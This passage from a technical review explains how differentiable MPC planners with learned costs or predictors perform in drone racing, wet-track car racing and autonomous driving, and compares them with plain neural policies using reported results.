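3. An MPC solver, which contains the drone's equations of motion and thrust limits, finds the plan with the lowest cost.
4. The drone executes the first action, and the cycle repeats.

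Training uses a policy-gradient method. The drone earns reward for moving towards the next gate, gains 10 points for passing it and loses 10 for crashing. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future reward from each state. Gradients pass back through the solver, as in the imitation experiments, but they change only the cost network and leave the equations of motion fixed.

Romero and colleagues compared this controller with a plain network that outputs commands directly and was trained the same way, and with a conventional MPC that follows a precomputed path. The table gives success rates in a realistic flight simulator.

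| Controller | Horizontal track | Vertical track | Vertical track with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.8% | 53.6% | 6.5% |
| Conventional MPC | 64.9% | 72.3% | 0% |
| Known physics, learned cost | 90.4% | 64.5% | 83.3% |

In the tests without wind, starting positions varied over a cube 3 metres wide, compared with 1 metre in training. In the wind test, the wind pushed with a force of 1.5 times the drone's weight during part of the flight, and neither learned controller had trained with it. The planner with the learned cost did better with wind than without, so the wind test probably used easier starting positions. The conventional MPC did best on the vertical track because it flew slowly, averaging 4.3 metres per second against about 10 for the other two. It was slower because it let gravity pull the drone down instead of turning upside down to accelerate.

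The planner with the learned cost also crashed less often than the plain network when Romero and colleagues changed the simulated drone after training, for example by making it up to 27% heavier. They credit the built-in dynamics model. If the planner's equations still used the original mass, its predictions for the heavier drone were slightly wrong, and the result shows that an approximate model is still useful.

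The two learned controllers, both trained only in simulation, performed about equally well on a real drone. On a track designed by a professional pilot, the planner averaged 5.40 seconds per lap and the plain network 5.39. The planner completed 87.5% of its runs and the plain network 85.7%, which could mean as few as 7 of 8 flights and 6 of 7. The real flights confirm the planner's speed, which reached 21 metres per second, but the evidence that it is more robust comes from simulation.

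The planner is also slow. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 21 minutes, and each command took 13.5 milliseconds instead of 0.5. The drone needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. Planning five steps ahead would have taken 37.5 milliseconds, so the real drone planned only two. The learned cost therefore had to represent nearly everything about the route.

### What the drone's cost means

A planner that looks two steps ahead can still act well if the cost of its final state accounts for everything that happens later. The ideal final cost is −V(x), where V(x) is the total reward the drone can expect from state x onwards. The solver needs a quadratic cost, and V is approximately quadratic near any state. The gradient of V determines the linear weights, and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, determines the squared ones. The critic learns V separately, so Romero and colleagues could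 check whether the cost network's weights were related to those derived from V.

They did this for a simpler task, hovering at a fixed point, with about 524,000 sampled states. A linear formula accurately predicted the learned weights from the critic's gradient and Hessian. The same procedure failed on random data, so having many numbers to combine does not alone explain the close fit.

The learned cost therefore seems to measure how well the end of the plan sets the drone up for the rest of the flight. This depends on the dynamics as well as the goal, so the cost would not keep its meaning on a drone with different physics. The same is true of the weight that made up for a short horizon in the one-step controller. The evidence comes from hovering, where the reward is itself quadratic and the theory fits best. Costs for racing may be harder to interpret, because the drone's target changes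 abruptly each time it passes a gate.

### A car on a wet track

Zhang and colleagues used their fast solver to train a racing controller for a full-size car, a Lexus LC 500. A network sets the planner's cost weights and target values, while the planner's equations always model a dry road. Each simulated training run had different tyre friction and a randomly placed puddle. Neither the network nor the planner received the friction value or the puddle's location.

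The real-world test was on an oval track with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The learned controller completed all four of its trials, which included 12 passes through a puddle. The same planner with hand-tuned weights spun out in all four. The learned weights on yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it moves) were on average about 100 times larger than the hand-tuned ones, so the planner avoided sliding. The learned controller also drove the 100-metre section with the puddle in 6 seconds, compared with an average of 8 for the passes that the hand-tuned version completed.

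The planner's dynamics were fixed, so what the policy learned about slippery roads went into the cost. Gros and Zanon's theorem covers the ideal case, where the cost fully compensates for a wrong model. The large weights are therefore better read as a precaution against conditions the model leaves out than as a measure of how much sideslip itself matters. The test on the real car did not include a plain network, and tuning the weights by hand for puddles might have closed part of the gap.

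### Driving among other cars

On a public road, planning also requires predicting what other drivers will decide, which no equation of motion covers. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) connects a neural network that predicts how another vehicle will move, a planner that picks the best of several candidate routes, and an iLQR controller that refines the choice. The model of the car itself is fixed. The cost is a weighted sum of collision risk, distance from the goal, two measures of lane keeping, and control effort.

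The data came from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded traffic scenes from Boston and Singapore. Engineers usually train the predictor for accuracy alone. Karkus and colleagues also scored each plan against the other cars' recorded movements and used the gradient of that score to train the predictor. They compared the two methods in 10-second simulations in which the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The table gives costs (lower is better) in hundredths, relative to a planner that ignores the nearest car.

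| Predictions for the nearest car | Total cost | Collision risk | Lane keeping | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor trained separately | 0.87 | −8.21 | 8.91 | 0.18 |
| Predictor trained through the planner | −4.37 | −8.20 | 4.84 | −0.99 |
| True future movements | −6.30 | −8.54 | 3.34 | −1.08 |

Both predictors lowered the collision cost by the same amount, but joint training made the driving steadier. The separately trained predictor sometimes forecast that another car would cut into the lane when this was unlikely, and the planner swerved to avoid it.

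In one variant, Karkus and colleagues dropped the accuracy loss and trained the predictor only through the planner. Its most likely forecast was off by 1.37 metres on average, only slightly worse than the 1.32 metres when it was trained separately. But the probabilities it assigned to different movements were much worse (8.01 against 0.42 on an error score), because the planner's cost doesn't depend on the spread of each forecast. So the network learned the part of the prediction that the planner uses. The conditions were more favourable than in pure imitation, because the cost was fixed and the loss included what the other cars actually did.

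Karkus and colleagues also tried learning the cost weights from human driving, except for the collision weight, which they kept fixed for safety. This lowered the mean squared distance between the planned and the human path from 0.38 to 0.32 square metres. The weight on control effort fell, and the weights on lane keeping and the goal rose.

*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) presents DIPP, a system trained on Waymo's driving data. DIPP plans with a fixed bicycle model, which is a simple description of how a car steers, and learns all the cost weights except those for safety and traffic lights. In closed-loop tests, its collision rate was 5%, compared with 7% for a version whose parts were trained separately. The paper warns that the learned weights may not reflect human priorities. One reason is that near-collisions are rare in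 recorded driving, so imitation training has few examples that show how much drivers care about avoiding them.

Designers can also use a fixed controller to train a position estimator rather than a cost or a prediction. In *MIND-Stack* (2025), a network that estimates a vehicle's position learns from steering errors, with gradients passed back through a standard steering rule. The system followed paths at least 11.93% better than earlier algorithms and worked on a small onboard computer in real-world tests.

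### Systems that learn their dynamics

When designers do need a learned model, they mostly train it on observed transitions. CALVIN's motion kernels and MPAIL2's model of a robot arm each have a separate loss for this. *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for simulated driving. Its agent predicts several trajectories with the model, scores them and combines the actions from the best ones. The losses that train the model cannot affect the part of the network that chooses actions, and the researchers report that this separation made the policy much more stable.

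Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models*, set out one such loss. A network f predicts how much action a will change the state s, and training minimises

‖Sim(s' − f(s,a), a) − s'‖²

where s' is the observed next state and Sim is a driving simulator with known equations. Suppose a car at position 10 takes an action that moves it to 12. If the network correctly predicts a change of 2, the simulator starts from 12 − 2 = 10, arrives at 12 and the loss is zero. If it predicts 3, the simulator starts from 9, arrives at 11 and the loss is 1. The loss is the same whether or not an expert would have chosen the action, so a reward cannot hide an error in the prediction. The paper adds that ordinary next-state prediction doesn't need a differentiable simulator, only recorded transitions.

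*Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) considers a machine with an unknown physical parameter. Training could adjust the planner's model to suit the task, but for real-world operation the paper favours setting the model to the current best estimate of the machine and training only the other parameters, such as those in the cost. *DiffTORI* instead learns its dynamics through the optimiser, so the preference for fitting the model to separate data is common but not universal.

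### Why designers supply the physics

These choices fit the view that losses on actions are better for learning costs than for learning dynamics. Once the dynamics are fixed, imitation becomes classical inverse reinforcement learning. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues learned 18 cost weights for a humanoid robot's balance from an expert that used the same dynamics model, which produced a usable controller. But these design choices are weak evidence about what could be learned from such losses, because designers who already have good equations have little reason to learn them. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, note that engineers often know a vehicle's dynamics accurately enough but find it hard to choose its targets and costs. Romero and colleagues list the need for known equations as a limitation of their method.

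Computing time is another likely reason. The drone's cost network runs once per command, whereas an iterative solver needs the derivatives of the dynamics at every step of the plan, in every iteration. A large neural network would therefore slow the solver down far more if it modeled the dynamics than if it only supplied cost weights. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) identified the solver as the bottleneck in Romero's method even with known physics. They moved it to a graphics processor, which greatly reduced training and response times in simulated drone racing without hurting performance.

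Speed does not fully explain why planners' dynamics are kept fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed in simulated racing even though their planner's cost network trained in 7 minutes, compared with 2.7 and 5.7 minutes for two plain networks.

Safety is a stronger reason. A rule that keeps the planned path on the road protects the car only if the dynamics model is accurate enough for the car to follow that path. If imitation produced a model that understated how far the car drifts in a bend, the plan could stay on the road while the car left it. East and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in their spring experiment.

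### Adding a planner to a learned policy

Policies without a built-in planner have become strong competitors to those with one. Hartmann and Naghizadeh point to driving policies that reached superhuman performance by practising against copies of themselves over millions of simulated kilometres. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a planner has to finish its calculation before every control deadline and struggles when a robot touches or releases objects, because the dynamics change suddenly. A learned policy responds quickly but may fail in conditions that differ greatly from its training.

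Hartmann and Naghizadeh use a planner to reduce that weakness. They start with a trained driving policy and replace its last part with an MPC solver that uses a fixed bicycle model and plans one second ahead. The network supplies the targets and cost weights. Additional constraints keep the planned path within the road edges and away from the four nearest vehicles. The planner incurs a large penalty for breaking a constraint, and the learned weights must add up to a fixed total so that they don't outweigh this penalty.

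The new policy, the student, learns by imitating the original policy, the teacher. The student gradually takes over the driving in simulation while the teacher supplies the correct action for each situation. The table shows failure rates, which combine collisions and leaving the road, for three students and the stronger of two teachers. The teacher had trained on driving scenes from CARLA and nuPlan, but the Waymo scenes were new to every policy.

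| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Student without a planner | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Student with a planner, no added constraints | 5.2% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Student with a planner and constraints | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.6% |

Without the added constraints, the planner did no better than a plain network. The improvement on nuPlan and Waymo therefore came mainly from those constraints, which engineers wrote and the planner applied to motion predicted by known equations. The learned costs and targets preserved the teacher's driving skill but did not add to it.

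The constraints used the simulator's exact map, and the planner used the simulator's equations of motion, so a real car with cameras would be a harder test. The policies were also fairly small, and Hartmann and Naghizadeh leave larger ones to future work. Adding the constrained planner took at most 3.3 hours, while training the stronger teacher took 11.4 hours. The weaker teacher made more of the mistakes that the constraints prevent, and its constrained student reduced the failure rate on CARLA from 24.5% to 18.0%.
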